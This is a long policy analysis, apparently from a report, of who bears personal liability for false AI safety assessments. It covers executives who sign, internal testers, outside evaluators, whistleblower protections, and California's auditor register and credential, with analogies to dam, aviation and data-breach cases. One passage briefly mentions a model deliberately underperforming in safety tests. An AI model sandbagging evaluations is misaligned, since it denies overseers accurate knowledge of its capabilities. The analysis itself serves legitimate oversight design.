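This civil case also illustrates the risk of scapegoating. The parent company says it had no part in the declarations, which qualified engineers in Brazil prepared. But in Antenne Bayern's *270 Tote bei Dammbruch in Brasilien*, the claimants' lawyer says that the Brazilian staff had doubts and gave a presentation to a German engineer, and that the decision to certify the dam came only afterwards. The court is trying to find out what the German engineer knew. Whoever is right, a local engineer's signature can help a head office distance itself from a decision, even if the head office made it.

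Courts can take longer to decide whether senior people should stand trial. In March 2024, an appeals court dismissed the case against Vale's former chief executive because it saw no evidence that he was involved. The Superior Court of Justice revived the case in April 2026, as Agência Brasil (2026) reported.

The Brumadinho dam disaster gives mixed support for personal responsibility. ECCHR says the Brazilian defendants have lost their engineering licences, years before any verdict. An AI evaluator usually has no licence to lose. But if the prosecutors are right, the risk of losing a licence or facing a homicide charge did not stop the engineers from certifying a dam they doubted. The client could end their contract at once, while the dam might have stood for years. Nobody can tell from this one disaster how many other engineers refused to sign for fear of the consequences.

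The criminal case over the 2015 collapse of another Brazilian dam, near Mariana, suggests that operators' staff may be easier to convict than certifiers. In September 2026, an appeals court convicted three managers of the mining company Samarco and sentenced two of them to eight years and nine months in prison, according to Radio Temblor's *Brasil. Condena penal sin precedentes en el caso de Mariana*. The court left in place the acquittal of VogBR, the engineering firm that had vouched for the dam. Both sides can still appeal.

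### After the signatory leaves

AI researchers and executives change jobs often, so the person who signed an assessment may be working for a competitor by the time somebody discovers it was wrong. A short-tenure signatory is someone who leaves the post soon after signing, often before any harm appears.

People remain responsible for what they did in a job after they leave it. One of the Brazilian engineers who testified in Munich said he had left TÜV SÜD some months before the dam collapsed, to take up a scholarship. He still faces criminal proceedings in Brazil, according to *ROUNDUP*, a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The report doesn't say that he signed the declaration.

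But the former employer loses most of its power over a signatory who has left, because it can no longer dismiss or demote them. It may also give up any claims against them in a departure agreement. Such an agreement doesn't bind injured people or prosecutors, who never signed it.

A departed signatory also loses control of the model. An executive who certifies a model in January and leaves in June should not answer for the company's decision to remove a safeguard in September. TÜV SÜD made a related point in 2019, when it described its declaration as an account of the dam's condition at the time it sent the document to Vale. That is fair for later changes, but it does not excuse a certificate that was already false when someone signed it.

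#### When time runs out

A limitation period is the time allowed for bringing a legal claim. Its length and starting point vary widely between countries and types of claim. For breach of contract, the period often starts when the breach happens, even if nobody has noticed. For negligence, it often starts when the damage occurs or when the victim could reasonably have discovered it, and for fraud it commonly starts when the fraud is discovered.

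The starting point of the time limit matters more for AI than for a bridge collapse, which happens in public. Suppose the limit is three years. An executive signs in January 2027, the model causes harm in March 2030, and a leaked email shows in September 2031 that the certificate was false. If the clock starts with the signature, the claim expires in January 2030, two months before anyone is hurt. If it starts with the harm, the victims have until March 2033, and if it starts with the discovery, they have until September 2034.

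Criminal cases also face time limits. The German limitation period in the Brumadinho case ends in January 2029, ten years after the collapse, according to ECCHR. Prosecutors who charged someone in early 2027 would have about two years left for a trial that depends on technical evidence from another continent.

#### Records and handovers

The developer usually holds the evidence. This can hurt victims, who need to prove what the signatory knew. It can also hurt an honest signatory who has left the company. Departing executives lose access to email, test logs and internal chat on their last day, so a signatory may remember asking about a failed test but have no copy of the answer.

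California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted versions of published safety documents, but an engineer's emailed warning to the signatory might never have been part of one. A better rule would require the developer to store everything the signatory saw before signing, in a form nobody can alter, for at least as long as anyone can bring a claim. The signatory should be able to use that file in their own defence without having to take trade secrets from the company.

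Handover notes deal with the period after a signatory leaves. The outgoing signatory would list failed tests, colleagues' warnings and promises the company has not yet kept. Within, say, 30 days, the successor would confirm that they had read the notes and state whether they stood by the certificate or wanted to change it. From then on, the successor could not blame the predecessor for a problem described in the notes.

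A successor has less reason than the original signatory to hide an old mistake, and a signatory who knows that a colleague will soon review their files has a reason to correct errors first. But a new signatory knows the system less well. If the post changes hands every six months, the company may never have a signatory who fully understands what they are signing.

UK financial firms that hire senior managers must ask each candidate's recent employers for a regulatory reference, which has to disclose certain findings of misconduct. A former employer must update the reference if it later learns of something serious. A similar rule for AI would make it harder for someone who signed a false certificate to avoid the consequences by changing jobs. It would also let a company harm a former employee who left after a disagreement about safety, so the person should be able to see the reference and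 reply to it.

#### Pay and indemnities

Withholding a bonus is easier than recovering one that has already been spent. A developer could pay a signatory's launch bonus over four years and cancel any unpaid part if the certificate turned out to be dishonest or careless. This works after the signatory leaves only if the contract says so. Under section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, chief executives and chief financial officers must repay certain bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts. The money goes to the company, not to the people who were harmed.

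Indemnities weaken the effect of personal liability. An indemnity is an employer's promise to pay an employee's legal costs and often any damages. Companies also buy liability insurance for their directors and officers. If a court orders a former executive to pay $2 million and the developer reimburses all of it, the shareholders bear the loss, as they would have if the victims had sued the company. The executive loses little apart from time and reputation.

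A ban on indemnities would go too far, because one lawsuit can ruin a person who did nothing wrong. The law commonly lets a company indemnify an officer who acted in good faith, which covers honest mistakes but not lies. For careless signatures, a compromise would be for the company to pay the legal costs and most of the damages, and for the signatory to pay a smaller sum, such as one year's bonus. A payment of that size is enough to make someone read the report, but they would not lose their home.

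### The departed executive in the invented case

The executive in the invented case had left nine months before the harm occurred, and may or may not have known about the five missing tests.

If the executive knew the certificate was false, leaving the company would be no defence. Customers who relied on it could sue for fraud, and a rule like section 906 would make signing it a crime. The strongest evidence would probably be messages between the executive and the head of safety testing, who knew the report was false. The developer would probably release them only under a court order, because they may also prove its own fault.

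If the executive did not know, a rule like section 906 would not apply. A rule like the Senior Managers Regime might still apply, depending on what a reasonable person in the post would have asked. An executive who requested the logs for all eight tests and received convincing forgeries took reasonable steps, but one who read only the word "passed" on the cover page probably did not.

If the executive had been required to certify that all eight tests ran to completion, they would have had a reason to ask for the five missing sets of logs before the release, which could have changed the outcome. A general statement that the model was ready to deploy would have given them much less reason to ask for them.

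Holding the executive personally liable would still bring the victims little money. Suppose the executive owns $3 million and received a $500,000 bonus for the launch. Even if the victims took everything the executive owned, they would recover only 1.5% of their $200 million loss. If the developer clawed back the bonus, it would keep the money unless a court or regulator ordered otherwise. An indemnity from the developer would help the victims only if they could not win against the developer directly, since the developer would be paying in either case.

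## Responsibility of a developer's own safety staff

In the invented case, the head of safety testing knew that the outside report was false but signed nothing, and the executive who signed the release may not have known. A rule that punishes false signatures would not cover the head of safety testing, so any responsibility they bear has to come from what they said, hid or failed to say.

### Who pays for an employee's mistake

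If an employee carelessly harms someone while doing their job, American and English law generally makes the employer pay. This is called vicarious liability. The victim doesn't have to prove that the company trained or supervised the employee badly. In principle the employee is liable too, but few people sue a salaried tester when they can sue the developer.

Suppose a tester forgets to switch off a model's safeguards and reports that the model can't write working malware. The developer releases the model, and a criminal uses it to shut down a factory. If the factory's owner can win a negligence claim at all, the developer will pay the damages. The developer can dismiss the tester, but in California it would struggle to recover the money from the tester, because section 2802 of the state's Labor Code makes employers cover losses that employees suffer as a direct result of doing their job.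 The section makes an exception for employees who obey an unlawful instruction that they believe to be unlawful.

An employee whose lie amounts to fraud is personally liable, even if a manager ordered it and the company is liable too. Prosecutors can also charge the employee with a crime, and a conviction can lead to prison.

Silence is a difficult case because people are not usually liable for fraud just for keeping quiet about something they knew, but they can be if they had a legal duty to disclose it, told a misleading half-truth, or took steps to hide the truth. For example, a tester who writes "the model passed three tests" and leaves out the five it failed has told a half-truth. It is probably not fraud if a tester reads a colleague's false report and doesn't mention it.

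### Authority or knowledge

One view is that responsibility should follow authority over the release. A tester can find a danger and describe it clearly, and the company can still launch the model. It seems unfair to blame the tester for that decision. Blaming testers could also be counterproductive, because specialists who fear that a court will read their doubts may stop writing them down, and executives would then lose information they need.

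Executives rely on their specialists for most of what they know about a system's safety. If only the person with authority can be blamed for a wrong assessment, a specialist risks no blame by keeping quiet about a problem.

The opposing view is that specialists who know a safety claim is false must answer for staying silent. This is convincing for plain facts, since anyone who knows that five tests never ran can say so in a one-line email. It is much less convincing for matters of judgement. A biologist who would put a risk at 20% when the report gives 10% is not hiding anything, and punishing such disagreements would make it dangerous to work on uncertain questions.

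The two views are compatible if each covers a different failure. The executive would answer for the decision, and the specialist for withholding a fact that the executive needed. The specialist's responsibility should then end once they have told someone with the power to correct the claim. This only works if the specialist can, without losing their job, reach someone other than the person who wants the false claim published.

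### Who can stop a release

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code for companies that supply broadly capable AI models. Its safety chapter, which the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website reproduces, asks these companies to divide responsibility for large-scale risks into four jobs:

- **Oversight** goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** goes to the executives who run activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product.
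- **Support and monitoring**, which includes conducting risk assessments, goes to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person must not also be responsible for research or product development.
- **Assurance** goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who tells the board or independent body whether the company's risk management is adequate.

A company that follows this plan is presumed to meet the code's requirement for clear responsibilities, though it can choose another arrangement, and smaller companies can use a simpler one. The company must also give these people enough staff, money and information, and enough computing power to run safety tests.

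The code follows the first view by making the head of product own the product's risks. It also separates the person who assesses the risks from the people who profit from a launch, but it does not give the chief risk officer a veto. The company promises to go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and to explain to the EU's AI Office how it decided. It could therefore overrule a chief risk officer who opposed a release and still comply with the code.

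OpenAI's internal testers can't block a release by themselves either. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's 2024 *Update on safety and security practices* says the committee and the full board can delay a release until safety concerns are addressed.

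The committee has apparently used this power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the *Musk v. Altman* trial that it had delayed releases. But according to OpenAI's 2024 post, company leadership briefs the committee on safety evaluations. The committee also receives regular reports on technical assessments, which should help if they come from the testers. If leadership writes or edits them, a bad result could be left out before the reports reach anyone who can act on it.

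In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Having them all report to a head of safety fits the EU code better than having them report to a product manager, provided the head of safety isn't also responsible for releasing products.

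Anthropic's October 2024 policy gave the final decision on releases to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Employees could anonymously report breaches of the policy to that officer, and the policy called for a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. Anthropic replaced this policy with a new version in February 2026. Naming an officer makes it easier to work out afterwards who approved a release, but the chief executive, who shares the decision, is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

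### Boeing's pilot and its delegated inspectors

Prosecutors have charged specialists inside companies over what they told regulators, with mixed results. The best-known example involves Boeing's 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down and contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot for the MAX, had dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) over how much training MAX pilots would need.

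In 2016, Forkner learned that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than he had told the FAA. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors alleged that he then kept the change from the FAA, which left MCAS out of its report on pilot training. A grand jury indicted him in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. The judge dismissed the first two, and in March 2022 a jury acquitted him of the rest.

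Forkner's lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers did not keep him informed and that he was a scapegoat. Boeing had agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge over the same events. An acquittal means only that the prosecutors did not prove their case. Still, the employee who speaks to the regulator may know less than the engineers, and has much less power than the executives.

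The crashes also drew attention to the Boeing employees whom the FAA allows to check that parts of a design meet the rules. They do this work on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing pays them and its managers decide on their careers. Forkner was charged over his own dealings with the FAA, not over a certificate issued in this delegated role.

Congress gave the delegates some protection in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act makes it illegal for a supervisor at a company that builds large airliners to interfere with a delegate's work, and the supervisor can personally face a civil penalty. Interference includes harassment or threats meant to influence the delegate's judgement, and assigning the delegate other duties that conflict with the inspection.

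The second kind of interference would be familiar at an AI company. If a manager asks a tester to help prepare next week's launch while finishing the safety report, that is not a threat, but it gives the tester a reason to hope for a good result. Unlike charges against a tester who gives in to this pressure, a similar rule for AI would punish the manager who applies it.

### The hack that Uber hid

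Joe Sullivan was Uber's chief security officer when two hackers stole data on about 57 million of its users and drivers in 2016. The Federal Trade Commission was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Sullivan had testified to the commission about the company's security ten days before he heard about the new one.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant to reward researchers who find security flaws, and did not report the theft. The hackers signed agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. In October 2022, a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious federal crime and actively concealing it. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025, rejecting the argument that Uber had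 made the hackers' access lawful by authorising it afterwards.

Sullivan was not convicted of running a careless security team. To prove misprision, prosecutors must show an act of concealment, so silence alone is not enough. An AI tester who discovered that a published result was false and told nobody would therefore be in a different position from Sullivan. The comparison would be much closer if the tester renamed the failed runs as practice runs while a regulator was asking about them.

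### SolarWinds and its security statement

A case about a published safety claim would be even more useful to AI developers, and for two years one seemed likely. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds software, which gave them access to customers' networks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It accused both of fraud and alleged that Brown had helped the company promote its security in public while knowing about serious weaknesses. It also accused the company of failures in its internal controls.

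In July 2024, the judge dismissed most of the case but let the fraud claims over a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website continue. These claims resembled a dispute over a system card, because the company had published a reassuring technical document and the SEC said internal records contradicted it. In November 2025 the SEC dropped the case permanently, so there was no trial and no ruling on whether Brown had misled anyone.

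The dismissal makes it hard to draw a firm rule from the case. The July 2024 ruling suggests that a specialist can face a fraud claim over a document on a company's website, even if it isn't a formal report to investors. But that was one judge's decision at an early stage, and Brown never got to put his evidence to a jury.

### Who can report a danger in California and Illinois

It is fairer to expect specialists to speak up if the law protects them when they do. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 both forbid frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting dangers or to use contracts to prevent such reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law's whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027.

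Both laws give special protection to a "covered employee". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines this as an employee responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by losing control of a model. Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law. Other employees must rely partly on older whistleblower laws.

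| | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Danger without a breach of the law | Covered employees with reasonable cause to believe it exists | The same, plus any employee with a good-faith belief, under the state's older Whistleblower Act |
| Breach of the AI law | Any employee with reasonable cause to believe it happened | Any employee acting in good faith |
| Where a covered employee can report | The Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem | The same, plus the state's emergency management agency |
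| Contractors | Not covered | Not mentioned as covered |

Reasonable cause is a stricter test than good faith. A tester who misreads a chart and sincerely concludes that a model has escaped its controls has acted in good faith. If a competent colleague would have quickly spotted the mistake, the tester may not have had reasonable cause.

Both laws require large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use this process. But LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, points out that a Californian who can't meet the stricter test for protection has no claim under the new section if the company identifies them and retaliates. Identifying them may not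 be hard in a safety team of ten people, and the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying.

It is also unclear who is covered. LawAI suggests the definition might include almost anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. A head of safety testing would surely qualify, but an engineer who maintains the test software and notices that it records crashes as failed attacks might have to argue in court that they are covered.

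Catastrophic risk has the same narrow meaning here as in SB 53's ban on false statements, so a risk that a tester expects to kill 40 people would not meet the 50-person threshold. For many employees, reporting a breach of the law is safer. LawAI notes that any employee who reports a misleading safety statement to the government is protected. The employee can then point to a discrepancy between two documents without having to estimate how many people might die.

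#### Retaliation and its price

California's law, as published on FindLaw, makes it easier for covered employees to prove retaliation. A tester who is dismissed after reporting a danger has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the tester anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order the developer to stop retaliating while the case continues, and can make it pay the tester's legal fees if the tester wins.

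An employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat to a developer than the government's penalty, which is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much in about ten minutes.

SB 315's list of million-dollar penalties includes false statements and missed audits but not retaliation, and the act creates no private right to sue. An Illinois employee who faces retaliation would therefore probably have to sue under the older Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 amends to cover reports about AI. SB 315 also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public disclosure, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 has nothing to do with reports. A court may well apply the exemption to section 20 reports, as the legislature must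 have intended, but a nervous employee shouldn't have to depend on that.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) says that officials must keep the identity of a caller to the Attorney General's hotline confidential during their initial review, but does not mention a similar duty after that. LawAI's criticism that California does not require confidentiality when employees go to the authorities therefore seems slightly too strong.

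Neither AI law expressly protects an employee who goes to a journalist.

#### Contractors and outside evaluators

California's legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections in the final weeks before it passed, in response to opposition. Developers often hire contractors to run safety tests or attack their models in search of weaknesses, and these contractors lack these protections even when they see the same results as a covered employee. LawAI thinks that some full-time, long-term contractors could persuade a court that they are really employees.

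Legislators could have defined "employee" more broadly. A separate Illinois General Assembly bill included contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical harm from AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's AI law has no whistleblower provisions. But New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and, according to LawAI, protects reports of serious danger to even one person.

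SB 53 does not protect outside evaluators if a developer cuts off their access after a report to the authorities. Their employees have slightly more protection, because general whistleblower laws apply to evaluators as employers. In Illinois, such a law can also cover an employee who warns a supervisor at a company that contracts with their employer. An evaluator's engineer who tells the developer that the evaluator invented test results might therefore have a claim if the evaluator dismissed them, provided they honestly believed the conduct was illegal or dangerous.

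### The head of safety testing in the invented case

The head of safety testing knew that the evaluator had run three tests but reported eight. Whether the head is personally liable depends on what they did after learning this.

If the safety staff told the executive before the release, they did what a reasonable version of the second view demands. They had no power to stop the launch, and the executive could no longer claim not to have known. An email would be far better evidence that they told the executive than an informal conversation would.

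If the head of safety testing said nothing, they might lose their job for failing to warn their employer, but outsiders would find it hard to sue them. Their silence would still damage the developer, because courts often treat what a senior employee learns at work as known to the company. A law that made specialists answer for known false claims would close this gap. The head of safety testing could easily have complied with it, because whether tests were missing was a question of fact that required no difficult judgement about the model.

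If the safety staff copied "passed all eight tests" into the system card, they made a false statement of their own. The hospital group that paid $3 million for access could sue them for fraud if it had relied on the card. Section 2802 would probably not protect them, even if a manager had told them to copy the claim, because they could hardly have thought doing so was lawful. If they deleted the evaluator's messages after an investigation began, they could face an obstruction charge like Sullivan's.

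If the developer were in California and the employee had wanted to report the false claim before the release, the employee, who is covered by SB 53, could have gone to the executive or the Attorney General. The danger itself might not have qualified, since $200 million of property damage is well below the $1 billion threshold, although the test is foreseeable harm rather than actual harm. If the developer had already used the eight results in a public claim about catastrophic risk, the employee could have reported that claim as a breach of SB 53 without predicting the size of any attack.

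## The view that a public body should license and discipline evaluators

On this view, a public body should license outside evaluators of AI systems, inspect their work, and remove those who are dishonest or careless, much as a medical board can stop a doctor from practising. A victim can sue only after the harm has happened, and an employee's warning achieves little unless it reaches somebody with the power to act on it, which the public body would have over evaluators.

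The Federation of American Scientists makes a related proposal in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), which calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. The Federation objects that safety claims about AI rest entirely on evaluations that developers produce themselves or buy from vendors they have selected. California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law-firm analysis published by Mondaq. Its two laws of September 2026 create a compulsory register and a voluntary credential, but neither is a licence like a doctor's.

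### What a licence adds to a lawsuit

To win damages from a careless evaluator, an injured person has to prove a long chain of causes from the report to the injury. A licensing body can discipline the evaluator without proving that chain. If an evaluator runs three tests but reports eight, the body can act as soon as it finds out, even if the model never hurts anyone.

An evaluator also has more to lose from a licensing body than from a lawsuit, because losing its licence means losing its future income. Suppose that skipping five of the eight tests saves the evaluator $250,000, and that losing its licence would cost it $3 million in future profits. If the licensing body checks the logs behind one report in ten and always notices missing tests, cheating has an expected cost of $300,000, which is more than it saves. If the body waits for complaints and catches only one cheat in fifty, the expected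 cost falls to $60,000, and cheating becomes profitable. Most evaluators are presumably more honest than this calculation assumes, but a licensing scheme without inspections would do little to deter the dishonest ones.

A licensing body can sometimes act faster than a court, as one did with the Brumadinho engineers. But those engineers were licensed when they certified the dam, and Arthur Young was a licensed accounting firm when it approved Osborne's accounts, so the fear of losing a licence doesn't always outweigh pressure from a client.

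Licensing might change that balance by making it harder for a developer to replace an evaluator who refuses to sign a doubtful report, because any other licensed evaluator would risk the same penalty for signing it. This works only if the licensing body finds out about the report and is willing to punish whoever signs it.

### Which audits California's register covers

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the enacted text of a California law on AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law defines an "AI auditor" as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses an AI system on behalf of someone else.

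A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. If an outsider checks whether a large developer follows the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish, that is probably a covered audit. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon and Irregular's hacking exercises probably aren't, because they measure a model's abilities and not the company's compliance. Anyone could therefore keep testing models for dangerous abilities without registering, although many of the claims that matter most to the public come from these tests.

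In an early draft, which appears on the legislation tracker LegiPlex, the definition covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to carry out. The enacted version also covers audits that companies buy voluntarily, which matters because neither of the new laws requires an audit.

Registering is easy. An auditor gives the agency:

- its business name and contact details;
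- the California laws under which it conducts audits;
- any relevant certifications;
- a description of its services in at most 500 words;
- a standard operating procedure, which names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims it makes about the accuracy of its methods.

The auditor may redact trade secrets from the procedure. It must report significant changes within 90 days. The act doesn't require an exam, minimum experience or insurance, so a new firm with no track record could register. The agency may adopt further regulations and professional standards, which could require more.

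Every advertisement for covered audits must show the auditor's registration number. The agency must also state prominently on its own website that registration is not an endorsement, but a hospital that sees a state registration number in an advertisement might easily assume that the state has checked the firm's work.

### What a registered auditor owes

A registered auditor must conduct covered audits according to widely recognised industry standards, as far as suitable ones exist. Its report to the client has to contain:

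- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with the documentation needed to show their basis;
- reasonable remedies for each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the client has followed its internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit's scope;
- the limitations of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in its evidence or access;
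- a signed and dated statement that the audit complied with the act.

The fifth item, the duty to list what the auditor left out, is probably the most useful. An auditor has to disclose that it promised eight tests and ran three, or that it never saw the logs. The duty helps less if the client and auditor agree on a narrow scope at the start, because it applies only to matters within that scope. Critics found ORCAA's audit of HireVue misleading because of what was outside its scope.

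The act requires the "AI auditor" to sign the statement, and the auditor may be a company. A firm could apparently comply by signing in its own name, without identifying the engineer who led the work. If a personal signature makes people more careful, the act could miss that benefit. The statement also certifies only that the audit followed the act's procedures, not that the AI system is safe.

Under AB 1405, the auditor's report goes to the client. The bill doesn't require the client to publish it or the auditor to send the state a copy. California's legislature had earlier tried to give officials better access through SB 1047. The LegiPlex summary says that bill would have required developers of covered models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026, keep the unredacted report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on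 request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he was worried about premature regulation, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*.

AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep its reports and the documentation behind them for at least ten years. This could help injured people more than anything else in the act, because it creates a second set of records outside the developer's control. An executive who left the developer years ago could also use those records to show what the auditor told the company before the release. But a dishonest auditor has an equally good reason to lose its files, though missing files would violate the act.

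#### Independence and the job offer

The act bars auditors from a covered audit if they have a financial, business, employment or other interest that one would reasonably expect to impair their independence. Ordinary payment for the audit doesn't count. Auditors also can't evaluate their own work, including systems they designed or operated for the client. If Apollo Research built a version of its monitoring tool for a developer, for instance, it probably couldn't audit that developer's monitoring.

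Two rules deal with people who move between developers and auditors. Someone whose job at the developer included material responsibility for the subject of the audit can't work on the audit for 12 months after leaving that job. People working on an audit can't seek, negotiate or accept employment with the client.

Before legislators amended the bill, the second rule would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client within 12 months of finishing the audit. Under the enacted text, an engineer can deliver a favourable report on Friday and apply to the developer on Monday. The ban on negotiating does not stop the engineer from hoping for that job throughout the audit.

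There is a decent argument for the weaker rule. Few people know how to test frontier models, and many of them will want to work for a developer later. A one-year ban might put them off working for evaluators. A shorter ban for the leader of each audit, perhaps three months, would have dealt with the worst cases while deterring fewer people. At the least, the rules could require the auditor to tell the agency when a client hires somebody who has just audited that client.

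#### Accountants

The act treats licensed accountants as having met its report and independence rules if they follow their profession's own rules, including its code of conduct and its standards for giving assurance. Their reports must still address the subjects that the act lists.

If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This could put accountants at greater risk than other auditors. A specialist AI firm that loses its registration can still test models in ways the act doesn't cover, but an accountant may also risk losing the licence that the rest of their business depends on.

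It may also give accounting firms a commercial advantage, since they can use compliance systems they already have. The effect on safety depends on what they are auditing. An accountant may be excellent at checking that a developer keeps proper records of its safety tests, but is unlikely to notice that a model deliberately underperformed in them. The act requires the members of every audit team to have the necessary expertise between them. Accountants satisfy that rule through their own professional standards on competence, so its effect will depend largely on how strictly the board applies those standards to AI.

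### How California can remove an auditor

Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency keeps these reports while the auditor is registered and for ten years afterward. It shares them with other state agencies when enforcement requires it.

An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting a violation to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against them for doing so, if they have reasonable cause to believe the violation happened. An evaluator's engineer who finds that a colleague invented results can therefore report it with legal protection. The agency would otherwise be unlikely to find out, since it doesn't automatically receive the audit reports.

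AB 1405 lets the agency investigate complaints but doesn't require it to, and sets out no programme of routine inspections. The agency can remove an auditor from the register for any violation, and can refer the case to the Attorney General or another authority. Before removing an auditor, it must give written reasons and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" the removal.

A chance to cure a violation makes sense for an auditor that forgot to put its registration number on an advertisement, but much less for one that invented test results, since running the missing tests a year later would not undo the lie. The act leaves the procedure to the agency, which would be wise to specify that fraud can't be cured.

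The act has other weaknesses as a disciplinary tool:

- **It sets no fine.** The agency can remove an auditor or pass the case on, but AB 1405 provides nothing in between for a violation that deserves more than a warning and less than removal.
- **It doesn't expressly forbid false findings.** Invented results would breach the duties to document results and to exercise objective professional judgement, so the agency could still act. A plain prohibition would have been easier to enforce.
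- **It says little about auditors who never register.** They break the law by selling covered audits, but removal from the register means nothing to them. The Attorney General would probably have to use California's general law against unlawful business practices.
- **It registers businesses.** Auditors don't have to list their owners or lead engineers. Unless the agency adopts a rule against it, people who ran a disgraced firm might register a new one under another name.

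The register also has no legal force outside California. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to be audited every year, and a firm that California has removed could still offer to do that work unless Illinois objected. An Illinois developer's lawyers would probably advise against hiring the firm, so publicity about the removal may still keep it from getting work there.

### Independent verification organizations

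Under SB 813, California will give a voluntary credential to some AI auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, designating them independent verification organizations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so the agency judges their competence before granting the credential. This makes SB 813 much closer to a licensing scheme than AB 1405 is, although auditors can work without the credential.

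The enacted text, which CalMatters reproduces, lists criteria that the agency must at least consider, including whether the organization has people with enough technical expertise and how it manages conflicts of interest. An IVO may charge the developer a reasonable market rate, but it can't accept terms that tie the payment to the result.

The independence criteria could cause problems. The agency has to consider whether an IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses, and whether it reaches its conclusions free from that company's control. If the agency reads the criteria strictly, METR might fail even though it takes no money from developers, because it depends on them for access and gave OpenAI the right to block some of its conclusions about Sol. A looser reading could let a developer keep the power to suppress an IVO's worst findings.

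A sensible compromise would let IVOs depend on developers for access without letting developers control their conclusions. An IVO's contract could let the developer remove trade secrets but give it no say in the judgement about risk. If developers refused to sign such contracts, the state would at least learn of it.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. They have to take account of:

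- failures to follow appropriate standards;
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure;
- conflicts of interest that impair independence;
- inadequate documentation;
- conduct that reasonably calls the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence into question;
- lapses in cybersecurity.

This list suits wrong safety assessments better than AB 1405's general reference to violations, because it includes misrepresentation in audit reports and doesn't explicitly require the misrepresentation to be deliberate. An evaluator that never opened its logs and reported crashed test runs as failed attacks could therefore lose its designation even if it believed the result. The last item would cover an IVO that let hackers steal an unreleased model.

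An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance, and any changes in funding that affect its independence. The first report is due a year or more after its designation, and later reports are annual. The IVO may redact sensitive details if it describes what it removed and why, and it must keep the full version for five years. The reports need not include the problems it found in AI models.

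Under SB 813's definitions, an IVO is an AI auditor, and an AI auditor conducts compliance audits, but a later section says an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. The legislature presumably wanted organisations that only test models to be able to apply. If so, the agency should state this clearly in its criteria, because AB 1405 mostly doesn't cover those organisations' work.

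### When the rules take effect

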